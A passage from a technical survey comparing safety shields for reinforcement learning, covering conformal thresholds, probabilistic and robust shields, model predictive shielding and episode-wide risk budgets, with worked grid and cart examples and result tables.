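| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

The strictest setting cut unsafe steps to a seventh of the number with a fixed threshold, without many more overrides. Setting α = 0.4 resulted in fewer overrides than the fixed threshold and less than a third as many unsafe steps. The improvement therefore came mainly from overriding at the right moments.

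However, the learned value determines which steps count as unsafe here, and the results do not include a count of real collisions. ACoFi adapts its margin to that same value, which gives it an advantage on this measure. Huriot and colleagues also compared ACoFi with only one fixed threshold, which they chose for its balance of safety and performance. A stricter fixed threshold might have closed some of the gap.

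The bigger concern is the number of goals reached, which fell from 5.9 to 1.2 with the fixed threshold. Most of the loss therefore comes from the backup policy acting over 40% of the time, and adapting the margin could not restore it. On a simpler task, in which a simulated car steers around two obstacles, every run reached all its goals. With the dynamics from training, the fixed threshold led to 1.2 unsafe steps in about 600 and ACoFi led to none. Under the largest change in dynamics, when random disturbances affected both speed and steering, ACoFi's advantage was smaller, with 2.4 unsafe steps against 3.4 for the fixed threshold.

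### Reacting to how bad a miss was

ACoFi's update is the same for a near miss and a serious crash, because e is either 0 or 1. In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) call this "severity-blindness" and address it by multiplying e by 1 plus a weighted cost of the violation. With a target of 0.2, a step size of 0.05, a weight of 10 and a violation halfway up the cost scale, the working rate falls by 0.29 instead of 0.04, so the controller immediately becomes much more cautious.

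Wu and colleagues prove bounds on both the long-run frequency of violations and their average cost. They measure real violations of a known constraint, which is clearly better than checking a critic against itself. But their safety condition covers h only at the next step, so a shield would need to combine this update with a prediction of whether the agent can recover.

### Ensembles with two-stage calibration

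Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, calibrate in a simulator, where they can observe what the backup policy achieves. They run the backup policy from one random state in each of many trajectories, which avoids sampling similar consecutive steps. They use the errors in 10,000 such cases to set a fixed margin for the switch.

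Changing the margin changes which states the system visits, so the first stage cannot guarantee safety by itself. The second stage freezes the switch, runs complete new episodes and counts those with a violation. For example, if 2 of 50 episodes fail, the switch is safe in at least 88% of episodes, with 95% confidence. This figure accounts for any errors in the critic and the backup policy, but it holds only for the same mix of starting states and the same dynamics.

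The test task was to overtake a car on a simulated highway while another car came the other way. Tabbara and colleagues trained five critics, each with its own backup policy, and ran 50 trials with each. The margins in the table are for a target miss rate of 6%.

| Switch | Margin | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Model 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Model 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Model 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
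| Model 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Model 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Ensemble, choosing a model at every step | – | 4% |
| Ensemble, keeping one model until the danger passes | – | 6% |

Adding a margin can make a weak shield policy perform worse. Of the five models, Model 2 had the largest margin and by far the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues explain that a large margin makes the backup policy take over far from any danger, in states it rarely saw during training. Lowering the target miss rate did not steadily reduce violations either.

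Another, simpler explanation is that a bad critic or an erratic backup policy produces both a large margin and many crashes, because the margin measures how much the critic overestimates what that policy can achieve. Ranking the five models by margin gives the same order as ranking them by violation rate. Five models are too few to prove much, but the match suggests that a large conformal margin is a reason to retrain the shield before using it.

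The ensemble lets the main policy act if any one of the five models rates the next state as safe. Each model has its own backup policy, and only one of these needs to be able to recover. However, the most optimistic of five estimates often understates the risk. If each bound fails 6% of the time, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 30%. In these trials, the ensemble did much better than its worst member and about as well as its better ones, since the difference between crash rates of 2% and 4% is a single crash.

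In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) do the opposite and use the most pessimistic of several critics. They worry that a hard threshold is sensitive to critic errors, so by default they only make risky actions less likely. For example, an action whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget by 2 units keeps about 14% of its original weight. This makes sense for a budget that many small costs use up, but it is a poor fit for a cart that one bad push can crash, because the push remains possible. In most of their tests, the soft and hard versions performed similarly.

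### Allowing for the wrong noise distribution

*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) limits how far real disturbances may differ from simulated ones and requires safety for every distribution within that limit. Its filter simulates many runs in which the main policy acts for a while and the backup policy then takes over. A run counts as a failure if it breaks the constraint, ends outside a set of states in which the backup policy can keep the system, or comes too close to doing either. The required clearance grows with the allowed difference between simulated and real disturbances. The filter chooses the latest takeover time for which an upper bound on the failure rate is acceptable.

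This gives a much stronger guarantee than a learned quantile, but it assumes a backup policy with a known safe set, and known bounds on the difference in disturbances and on how strongly disturbances affect safety. DRPO provides none of these for its shield policy. Cherenson and colleagues could not easily verify a backup policy for their racing car and fighter jet either, and used hand-designed controllers instead. Under realistic disturbances, the filter still increased the share of trials in which the racing car safely completed half a lap from 76% to 92%, with the backup policy active only 2.3% of the time.

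On a simpler simulated vehicle, they varied the failure probability that the filter tolerates, with 25 starting states for each setting:

| Tolerated failure probability | Safe runs | Time under the backup policy | Time to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 100% | never reached |
| 0.05 | 88% | 22% | 7.5 s |
| 0.1 | 80% | 26% | 7.4 s |
| 0.5 | 12% | 32% | 6.5 s |

In the first row, the vehicle stalled. It had the best safety record of the four settings but spent the whole time circling under the backup policy. In the last row, 88% of runs failed although the tolerance was 50%. Cherenson and colleagues explain that the guarantee applies each time the filter runs, so uncertainty builds up over an episode. A designer can divide a total risk budget among the steps, but this makes each check stricter and stalling more likely.

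### Missing a 99% target on the Hopper

*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, October 2026) tested a learned switch whose threshold is a probability of success. Its critic estimates how likely a given policy is to reach a target without first failing. In training, the value is 1 at the target, 0 at a failure, and otherwise the estimate for the next state.

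The target was essential. A critic trained only on failures rated every state of the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, as unsafe, including the 23.6% of test states that were safe. The critic's only fixed training values were the zeros at failures, and these spread to every other state. A shield with such a critic would override every action. DRPO's critic is better protected against this because h gives it information at every safe step.

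In the shield test, the main policy had learned to hop fast without disturbances, and the backup policy had learned to hop with them. The backup policy took over whenever the predicted probability of success after the main policy's next action was below 99%. The robot had to move 6 metres without falling. The results are averages over 11 seeds with 100 runs each.

| Largest disturbance | Success with the shield | Success without it |
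|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| 0.15 m/s, as in the critic's training | 97.2% | 90.8% |
| 0.20 m/s | 91.0% | 83.1% |

The shield helped at every level, but it missed the 99% target at the two higher ones. Although the dynamics at 0.15 m/s had not changed since training, the failure rate was almost three times the permitted 1%. Fontanari and colleagues suspect that the main policy took the robot into states unlike those in the critic's training data, which came from the backup policy.

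Better data might not be enough, because here too the risk adds up over repeated checks. Suppose the critic is exact, and each of the main policy's steps has a 1% chance of causing a fall but otherwise leaves the robot in a state from which the backup policy always succeeds. Every step then passes the check, but the robot has a 63% chance of falling within 100 steps.

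## Comparison with shields computed from a model of the environment

A learned risk estimate needs calibrating because the true risk is unknown. A designer with a model of the environment can instead compute the risk before training and build a runtime shield from the result. Such a shield can come with a proof of safety, which DRPO lacks, but the proof holds only if the model is accurate.

### A rule, a model and a game

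Alshiekh and colleagues explain their method with a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The controller can open or close an inlet valve, but after each change it must leave the valve alone for three seconds to limit wear. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The agent has to learn to save energy, because nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

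The designer writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. G means "always" and X means "at the next step". G(level > 0) means that the tank never runs dry, and G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close) means that a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more steps. The designer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states. It must include every change that can happen in the environment, and may include some that never happen.

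An algorithm then treats control as a game. The environment picks the next water level from those that the abstraction allows, the controller picks a valve setting, and the controller loses if it breaks the rule. The algorithm works backwards from the losing positions to find the winning region, which contains every position from which the controller can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the game in this region.

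The tank's game has 602 positions, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres, enough to fill the tank from 94 litres.

The winning region does the same job as DRPO's feasible set, but the algorithm computes it exactly. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a safe action always exists inside it, and that the shield blocks an action only if a violation could follow in some environment that fits the abstraction. But the game does not include probabilities, so the shield blocks such an action whether the chance of a violation is one in a million or 100%.

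### Masking actions or correcting them

A pre-shield masks actions by giving the agent a list of safe ones, while a post-shield replaces an unsafe choice, as DRPO's switch does.

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, so the agent never has to learn from overridden actions, but the learning algorithm must handle a list that changes at every step. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training.

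Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the post-shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected actions found the best path.

The usual convergence proofs still apply under either kind of shield if the learner has access to the shield's memory, such as how long the valve has been open, and if a post-shield always draws its replacement actions from the same distribution. DRPO's shield policy breaks the second condition while it is learning, as does Recovery RL's backup policy.

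### Risk on a slippery tile

In many environments no useful action is completely safe, and a classical shield would forbid almost everything. A probabilistic shield allows some risk. Consider a robot on this grid:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | A (dry) | B (dry) | C (dry) |
| Middle row | D (ice) | E (ice) | goal |
| Bottom row | lava | lava | lava |

The ice slopes towards the lava. On an ice tile, the robot moves as intended with probability 0.9 and slides one tile down with probability 0.1. If the robot drives into an outer wall, it stays where it is unless it slides.

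Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action now and the safest actions from then on:

risk(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′)

P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and V(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from s′. Using the lowest achievable probability resembles DRPO's assumption that the shield policy acts after the proposed action.

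In the grid, V is 1 in the lava and 0 at the goal and on the dry tiles, where the robot can stay off the ice for ever. On either ice tile the safest action is to go up, which gives V = 0.1. The shield compares each action's risk with a threshold and produces a mask, in which 1 means allowed and 0 means blocked:

| Position and action | Risk | Mask at 0.15 | Mask at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: up, left or right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
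| A: down, to D | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| D: up, to A | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10 | 1 | 1 (fallback) |
| D: right, to E | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| D: left, into the wall | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| D: down, into the lava | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.05, every action on D is too risky. The shield then falls back on the least risky one, so the robot can still go up.

Pranger and Könighofer's Python library, TempestPy, computes these risks from a model and applies them as a pre-shield or post-shield. Writing the model is usually the hard part, so they also provide MiniGridSafe, a set of grid environments that generate their own models.

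The first test used a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, with five runs per setting. Shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. An unshielded agent also learned the task reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. In a second grid, where an adversary tries to catch the agent, the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture. The same software produces the environment and the shield's model, so these results show how well a shield can work when its model is exactly right.

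Like DRPO's β, the threshold applies to each check separately, so the risk can add up. With a threshold of 0.15, the shield lets the robot go back and forth between A and D, and after ten visits to the ice there is a 65% chance that it has landed in the lava. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that such shields therefore give no guarantee for the whole episode.

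### A risk budget for the whole episode

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this problem by adding to the state a number q, the probability of a violation that the agent may still accept. At the start, q equals p, the limit for the whole episode.

Before training, value iteration computes V. It assigns a safety cost of 1 to unsafe states and repeatedly updates every other state from the values of its possible successors. Ordinary value iteration approaches V from below, so stopping it early understates the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a version that guarantees an upper bound.

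At each step, the agent chooses an action and also the budget q(s′) that it will have in each possible next state. The choice must meet two conditions:

Σ P(s′|s,a)·q(s′) ≤ q

q(s′) ≥ V(s′) for every possible next state s′

The average budget therefore cannot rise, and the agent can never enter a state with less budget than the safest policy needs there.

Suppose the robot starts on A with a budget of 0.15. It may step down to D and keep the whole 0.15. Going back up uses 0.1 for the possible slide, so the budget on A can then be at most (0.15 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.056. Another visit to the ice needs 0.1, so the shield blocks it. The robot could still use up the remainder by going down with probability 5/9, because the first condition applies to the average over random choices. The total risk would then be 0.1 + 0.9 × 5/9 × 0.1 = 0.15.

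The safety proof follows from the two conditions. In an unsafe state V is 1, so the budget must also be 1. If the episode reaches an unsafe state with probability x, those cases alone contribute x to the average budget. The average started at p and cannot rise, so x is at most p. This argument holds for any policy, including the poor ones at the start of training. However, the limit applies to each episode separately, so with p = 0.01, a thousand training episodes could still include about ten violations.

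The shield also permits the best safe policy, because any policy that stays within the overall limit can set each budget q(s′) to its true risk from s′ onwards, and these budgets satisfy both conditions. If the computed V is slightly too high, the best permitted return is slightly lower, and it approaches the optimum as V becomes exact, provided that some policy is strictly safer than the limit.

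This seems to contradict a theorem by Heck and colleagues, who prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the probability of a violation and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. A shield whose only input is the agent's path so far cannot distinguish these policies, so it has to block some safe ones to enforce the limit.

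The budget avoids the problem because the agent has to commit in advance. It can give one state a budget of 1 and the other 0, but it cannot give both 1. The drawback is that the policy has to learn to set budgets, so this shield cannot simply be added to a finished controller. Heck and colleagues' own safe shields do not need budgets from the agent. They start out very restrictive and permit more as they process recorded histories, but they can need many histories.

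Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on media streaming, several grid worlds and a version of Pacman with over 100,000 states, with limits on the violation probability between 0.001 and 0.05. PPO with the shield stayed within the limit throughout training on every task. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also seemed to learn the constraints, but neither optimised the reward on every task. The shield slowed learning noticeably in a grid where the robot had to cross a bridge over lava, because the direct route was too risky.

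Computing a shield from a model requires the probabilities of all transitions that affect safety. It does not require the rewards, and the model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the coins in Pacman.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Several papers from 2026 estimate the transition probabilities from data. Suppose the robot has tried to move on the ice 50 times and slid five times. The estimated probability of sliding is 0.1, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives an upper limit of 0.29 at 95% confidence. A robust shield uses the worst value in the range, so at a threshold of 0.15 it blocks the ice. If the observed rate stays at 10%, the upper limit falls to 0.15 after about 740 attempts and the shield lets the robot step down.

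Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the budget method to ranges of transition probabilities. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, the limit on violations also holds in the real environment. As the ranges shrink, the agent's return gets closer to the best safe return. Never observing a transition does not prove that it is impossible, so the method also needs either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for every possible transition.

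The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 simulator samples for each state-action pair. With small and medium samples, a shield that treated the estimates as exact often missed its safety target, while the robust shield met it but earned less reward. On a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could meet the target. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, which is too few to check a small violation probability, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the experiments.

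Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a robust shield from a fixed dataset, for cases where the agent cannot experiment. They assume that the possible transitions and the unsafe states are known, and set the ranges so that all of them hold together with at least 90% confidence. Their shield evaluates each action separately, without counting risks already taken, so the problem of repeated visits to the ice remains.

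Each experiment ran 1,000 times on four benchmarks. The shield helped most when data were scarce. On Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies avoided the holes but never reached the goal when datasets were small. On randomly generated problems, even the shielded policies sometimes reached unsafe states, because many actions carried some risk.

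In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), the agent knows which transitions are possible and estimates their probabilities while it learns, without a dataset or a simulator that can start from any state. By default, the algorithm recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes and looks 100 steps ahead for a violation, with a threshold of 5%.

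The results, averaged over 100 runs, were mixed. In a task with checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy failed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in 3.9% with the adaptive one. But the average reward was 8.3 with the adaptive shield and 19.9 with a shield computed from the true probabilities, which had a similar failure rate of 4.5%. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes with the adaptive shield were unsafe, above its 5% threshold. Brorholt and colleagues explain that familiar states look safer because their ranges are narrower, so the shield can keep the agent on a mediocre route that it knows well. DRPO could have the same problem, since its predicted spread also tends to be smaller in familiar states.

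How far the shield looked ahead also mattered. In a task with a choice of two roads, each 100 steps long, shields that looked at most 75 steps ahead let the agent take the risky road, and it failed 40.1% of the time. With a shield that looked 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road and never failed.

Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield for its random exploratory actions, which make up 5% of its choices, so that a cautious shield does not block the data that would correct it. Without this exception, the agent missed better routes in two of the five tasks. But with it, the shield does not fully protect the agent during training, when DRPO's shield policy matters most.

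### How these shields differ from a shield policy

| | Classical shield | Probabilistic shield with a budget | DRPO's shield policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | safety rule and a cautious abstraction | unsafe states and transition probabilities, or ranges for them | a constraint signal h and experience |
| Guarantee | no violations if the abstraction is right | limited probability of a violation per episode | none, only a learned estimate |
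| Continuous states and actions | through a finite abstraction | through a finite abstraction | directly |
| Computation before use | solving a game | value iteration, then training | training several networks |
| Computation at each step | looking up an action | choosing an action and budgets | running both policies and the critic |
| If no action is safe | cannot happen inside the winning region | cannot happen if the limit is achievable at the start | the shield policy acts anyway |

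The largest practical difference is how much information about the environment each method needs. Even when a robust shield learns its probabilities, it needs samples for every combination of state and action. With 100,000 states and five actions, taking 100 samples of each combination would require 50 million transitions, whereas DRPO trained on the cart task with about 50,000 real steps. DRPO needed so few because its neural networks generalise from visited states to similar ones, but for the same reason nobody can guarantee that its predictions are right.

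The number of states also limits the use of computed shields on machines with continuous state variables. Dividing each of the cart's four variables into 50 intervals gives 6.25 million states, and each further variable multiplies that number by 50. TempestPy lists every state explicitly, so for now it is suitable only for small problems.

A good abstraction can avoid much of this computation. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded a simulated car whose position varied continuously, but the shield only had to track which walls were within 60 pixels. The shield took two seconds to compute, and the car never crashed. Such abstractions are harder to find for a robot that senses hazards by lidar. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that rules for real robots should cover continuous states and actions directly, and they design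 a shield that does so.

Both kinds of shield need little computation at each step. They differ more when the safety rule changes, because a small computed shield takes seconds to rebuild, while DRPO's critic and both of its policies would need further training.

The table's last row holds only if the model is right. If the real environment does something that a classical shield's abstraction rules out, the controller automatically wins the game, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. From then on, the shield treats every action as safe and blocks nothing. A designer should therefore add an alarm and a default action, such as braking, for this case. DRPO's shield policy can still take over in unexpected situations, provided that the critic detects the danger.

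## Comparison with shields that simulate a backup policy or budget risk

A shield computed in advance has to cover every state, including many that the system will never visit. A designer with a model can instead check each action as the system runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) does this by simulating the backup policy before each action. The approach suits robots that meet new surroundings, because the simulation needs only the obstacles that the sensors currently detect, not every possible layout.

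Model predictive shielding needs an accurate model, a backup policy and an invariant set, which is a set of states in which the backup policy is known to keep the system safe for ever. For a car, the invariant set could be standing still in a clear spot. Each step goes as follows:

1. The shield simulates the main policy's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
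3. If the simulation reaches the invariant set without a violation on the way, the system executes the proposal.
4. If the simulation hits a violation or runs out of steps, the system executes the backup policy's action instead.

Consider again the point that moves along a line, must stay within 5 units of the centre, and can accelerate or brake by at most 0.5. Its invariant set is every permitted position at speed zero. Each step lasts 0.2 time units, and the main policy always proposes full acceleration outwards:

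| Step | Position and speed now | After the proposal | Stopping point under full braking | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 and 0.8 | 4.17 and 0.9 | 4.98 | accelerate |
| 2 | 4.17 and 0.9 | 4.36 and 1.0 | 5.36 | brake |
| 3 | 4.34 and 0.8 | 4.51 and 0.9 | 5.32 | brake |

From step 2 onwards, the point brakes towards 4.98, where the simulation at step 1 stopped. Braking from a speed of 0.9 takes nine steps, so with N = 5 the first simulation would have ended before the point stopped, and the shield would have rejected a safe action. Too short a simulation reduces reward but not safety. Bastani notes that the shield can therefore stop a slow simulation early and treat the action as unsafe.

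### Why the system stays safe

Call a state recoverable if the backup policy can reach the invariant set from it within N steps without a violation. The proof shows that a recoverable state always leads to another one:

- If the system executes the main policy's proposal, the shield has just checked that the next state is recoverable.
- If the system executes the backup policy's action, it moves one step along a route that is already known to be safe. The rest of the route is still safe and one step shorter. If the system is already in the invariant set, the backup policy keeps it there.

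The system starts in the invariant set, so its first state is recoverable, and by induction so is every later state. A recoverable state is never a violation, so no violation happens.

The proof assumes nothing about the main policy and very little about how the backup policy behaves outside the invariant set. A poor backup policy makes fewer states recoverable, which restricts the main policy but does not endanger the system. The backup policy can therefore be a neural network until the system reaches the invariant set, and a learned shield policy could be that network. Only the controller used inside the invariant set needs to be verifiable.

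Bastani tested this combination on a cart and pole. A simple linear controller balanced the pole near upright, and a neural network (the recovery network) learned to bring the cart and pole into the region where that controller works. The main policy had learned to move the cart to the right in episodes of 200 steps. At that length, it was safe without a shield and travelled further than the shielded version. In episodes of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited without a shield were safe, while the shielded cart stayed safe throughout. A version without the recovery network was also safe but hardly moved. Bastani computed the invariant set with a polynomial approximation of the cart's physics, so the proof does not strictly cover this experiment.

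### Simulation compared with a learned critic

DRPO and model predictive shielding both judge an action by whether the backup policy could still keep the system safe after it. DRPO trains a critic in advance, so checking an action takes one evaluation of a small network. Model predictive shielding simulates the backup policy after each action, which takes up to N evaluations of both the model and the backup policy. If outcomes are random, it has to repeat the simulation for many sampled futures.

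In return, the simulation avoids several of the critic's errors. It has no discount that could hide a distant violation. It always uses the current backup policy, whereas a critic lags behind whenever the shield policy changes. It also generalises from similar states only through the model.

A simulation can wrongly approve an action if its model is inaccurate. If the point's brakes are 10% weaker than the model assumes, braking from position 4.17 at speed 0.9 takes 0.90 units instead of 0.81, so the point stops at 5.07 and the action that passed at step 1 leads to a violation. The induction no longer holds, because a state that is recoverable in the model may not be recoverable in reality. An engineer can find such errors fairly easily by comparing each predicted state with the next observed one. A critic's prediction of the worst future h is harder to check in normal operation.

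A simulation that finds no violation within N steps may still end in a state that satisfies the constraints but from which a later violation is unavoidable. Requiring the simulation to end in an invariant set rules this out, but DRPO's robots start without one. DRPO's critic can predict violations far in the future without a verified set, but less reliably.

The car experiments by Oh and colleagues favoured simulation over a learned critic where a good model was available.

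### Simulating in a learned model

When nobody can write down the dynamics, the agent can learn a model of them and use it for simulation. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) does this for Atari games that the agent sees only as images. Another paper by Goodall and Belardinelli that year calls a method of this kind approximate model-based shielding (AMBS). The agent learns a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a short description and predicts how that description will change. A second policy learns to minimise the predicted cost of violations and takes over when the shield detects a danger.

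Unlike Bastani's check, the 2023 check simulates the main policy's future rather than the backup policy's, so it can reject an action from which the backup policy could easily have recovered. It also replaces the invariant set with a safety critic, which estimates the cost beyond the end of each simulation. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the need for this with the example of a conveyor belt that leads to a pool of acid. A robot that looks only two squares ahead steps onto the belt before detecting that it cannot get off, but a critic can learn that the belt itself is dangerous.

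They also calculate how many simulated futures the shield needs. Estimating a violation probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 futures, and to within 0.01 takes about 18,400. This calculation assumes that the world model is exact, so they call the shield approximate. In preliminary tests on a few Atari games, the shield reduced the rate of violations and sometimes sped up learning.

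*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses Bastani's design but learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with every prediction. The variance is large where data are scarce. The method starts with a linear backup controller and a precomputed invariant set for it.

The shield calculates how uncertainty spreads instead of sampling futures. It predicts a mean and a covariance for the state after the proposed action and after each later step under the backup controller. Each pair defines an ellipsoid that should contain the true state. The shield allows the action if every ellipsoid lies inside the permitted region and the last one lies inside the invariant set. The designer's tolerated risk sets the size of the ellipsoids. For a risk of 0.01%, they extend 3.7 standard deviations from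 the mean.

This resembles DRPO's rule of adding standard deviations to a mean, but it applies to the state at each moment. A Gaussian is more plausible for that state than for the worst value over a whole future. But each limit at each simulated step gets the full tolerance, so the chance of crossing at least one can be higher than the designer intended. The guarantee also requires well-calibrated models and uncertainty that stays roughly Gaussian throughout the simulation.

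Calculating the ellipsoids is faster than sampling at low risk levels, because the calculation takes the same time whatever the tolerance. Showing by sampling that a risk is below 0.01%, with 99% confidence, takes about 46,000 simulated futures without a failure. (The paper gives this number for a risk of 0.001%, but that would take about 460,000.)

The method had no violations by the end of training on any of ten simulated tasks, with five runs each, though it had some earlier, before the models were accurate. Its returns were often similar to those of model predictive shielding, which was given the exact dynamics and an environment without noise. A proof of safety does not show that the main policy can do anything useful. On the Hopper, the shield overrode the main policy at every step, so the robot stood still for 1,000 steps and collected exactly 1,000 points for not falling. This was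 probably because the linear controller's invariant set was too small for the robot to hop and still return to it.

### Adding up the risk over an episode

RECREG (October 2026) has a theorem that connects the risk of each action to the risk of a whole episode. At step t, its shield permits an action only if the probability of ever violating the constraint, with the backup policy acting afterwards, is below a limit ε_t. Goodall and Belardinelli state that the probability of a violation in the whole episode is at most ε if two conditions hold:

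- The step-wise limits add up to no more than ε.
- The backup policy's own risk at the start is below ε.

The main policy can be anything, including an untrained network.

This follows from dividing the episode into stretches, each of which starts when an action of the main policy passes the check and includes any overrides that follow. Within a stretch, the system takes one action from the main policy and then follows only the backup policy, exactly as the check assumed. The probability of a violation in a stretch that starts at step t is therefore below ε_t, and the probability of a violation in at least one stretch is at most the sum of these limits.

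This argument, like the published proof, leaves out any overrides before the first permitted action. The risk from those overrides is the backup policy's own risk at the start, which can be almost ε, so the total could approach 2ε. A designer can correct for this by reserving part of the budget for the backup policy, or by starting in a state where the backup policy has no risk.

The same accounting shows how little a quantile rule promises over a long episode. Suppose that an episode has 1,000 steps and the designer accepts a 5% chance of a violation:

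| Rule | Risk allowed per check | Sum over 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Even split of the 5% budget | 0.005% | 5% |
| β = 0.999 | 0.1% | 100% |
| β = 0.977 | 2.3% | 2,300% |
| β = 0.841 | 16% | about 16,000% |

DRPO used the last two levels. At β = 0.977, the sum passes 100% after 44 checks and no longer limits the episode's risk. The cart may still avoid crashing, because most of its actions may be much safer than the rule requires, but the designer cannot convert β into a violation rate per episode.

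Meeting the even split would require β = 0.99995, or 3.9 standard deviations above the mean with a Gaussian critic. The earlier action with μ = −0.20 and σ = 0.08 passes at two standard deviations but fails at 3.9, where its quantile is 0.11. It would pass only if σ fell to about 0.05. Showing with 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below 0.005% would also take about 60,000 trials without a violation.

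A less wasteful method adds up the predicted risks of the executed actions instead of their limits. If the critic gives 990 actions a negligible risk and the other ten a risk of 0.6% each, the total is 6%. This total is useful if the critic is accurate that far into the tail.

### Ways to split the budget

An even split wastes any risk left unused on safe steps and requires a known episode length. For episodes without a fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest limits that shrink with the square of the step number. With a 5% budget, the first step gets 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. The total never exceeds 5%, but the main policy has almost no freedom after the first few steps.

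They also describe a running budget. After each step, they subtract only the risk of an immediate violation and adjust the remainder to reflect that the system has survived. With a budget of 5% and an immediate risk of 0.1%, about 4.9% remains. Subtracting the action's full predicted risk each time would count the same future danger repeatedly.

As described, this rule can exceed its risk budget when an action makes a later violation unavoidable. For example, an action might have a 4% chance of leading to a state where no violation has occurred yet but one is unavoidable, and no risk otherwise. It passes the check because 4% is below 5%. Its immediate risk is zero, so the budget stays at 5% and the agent may take an equally risky action at the next step. After ten such actions, the probability of an eventual violation is 34%. The probabilistic shield of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and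 Goodall avoids this because it must assign a budget of 1 to any state from which a violation is unavoidable.

Strict step-wise limits also require a very accurate model. When RECREG estimates the transition probabilities from experience, the number of times it must visit each state-action pair grows with (H/ε′)². H is the number of steps within which a danger must become apparent, and ε′ is an error margin smaller than the step-wise limit. For H = 30 and an error margin just below 0.005%, this factor alone is about 360 billion.

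### RECREG's results

Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with the probabilistic shield on four small tasks. Both methods received the exact transition probabilities:

| Task | Target probability of safety | RECREG: safety, return | Probabilistic shield: safety, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951, −21.4 | 0.990, −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000, 1.00 | 0.978, 0.93 |
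| Colour bomb grid | 0.99 | 0.997, 26.3 | 0.985, 19.0 |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.993, 0.966 |

RECREG achieved higher reward on every task. On media streaming, its measured safety was 0.009 below the target, a gap equal to the reported margin of error. The probabilistic shield narrowly missed its target on the colour bomb grid. Neither miss is strong evidence against the theorems, since the measured safety of a method that uses its whole risk budget will be slightly below the target about half the time.

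The returns are more surprising, because the probabilistic shield permits the best safe policy, while RECREG's step-wise limits may rule it out. Goodall and Belardinelli explain that the probabilistic shield makes learning harder because the agent has to choose a budget for every possible next state as well as an action. Both also helped develop that shield, so they are unlikely to have implemented it carelessly.

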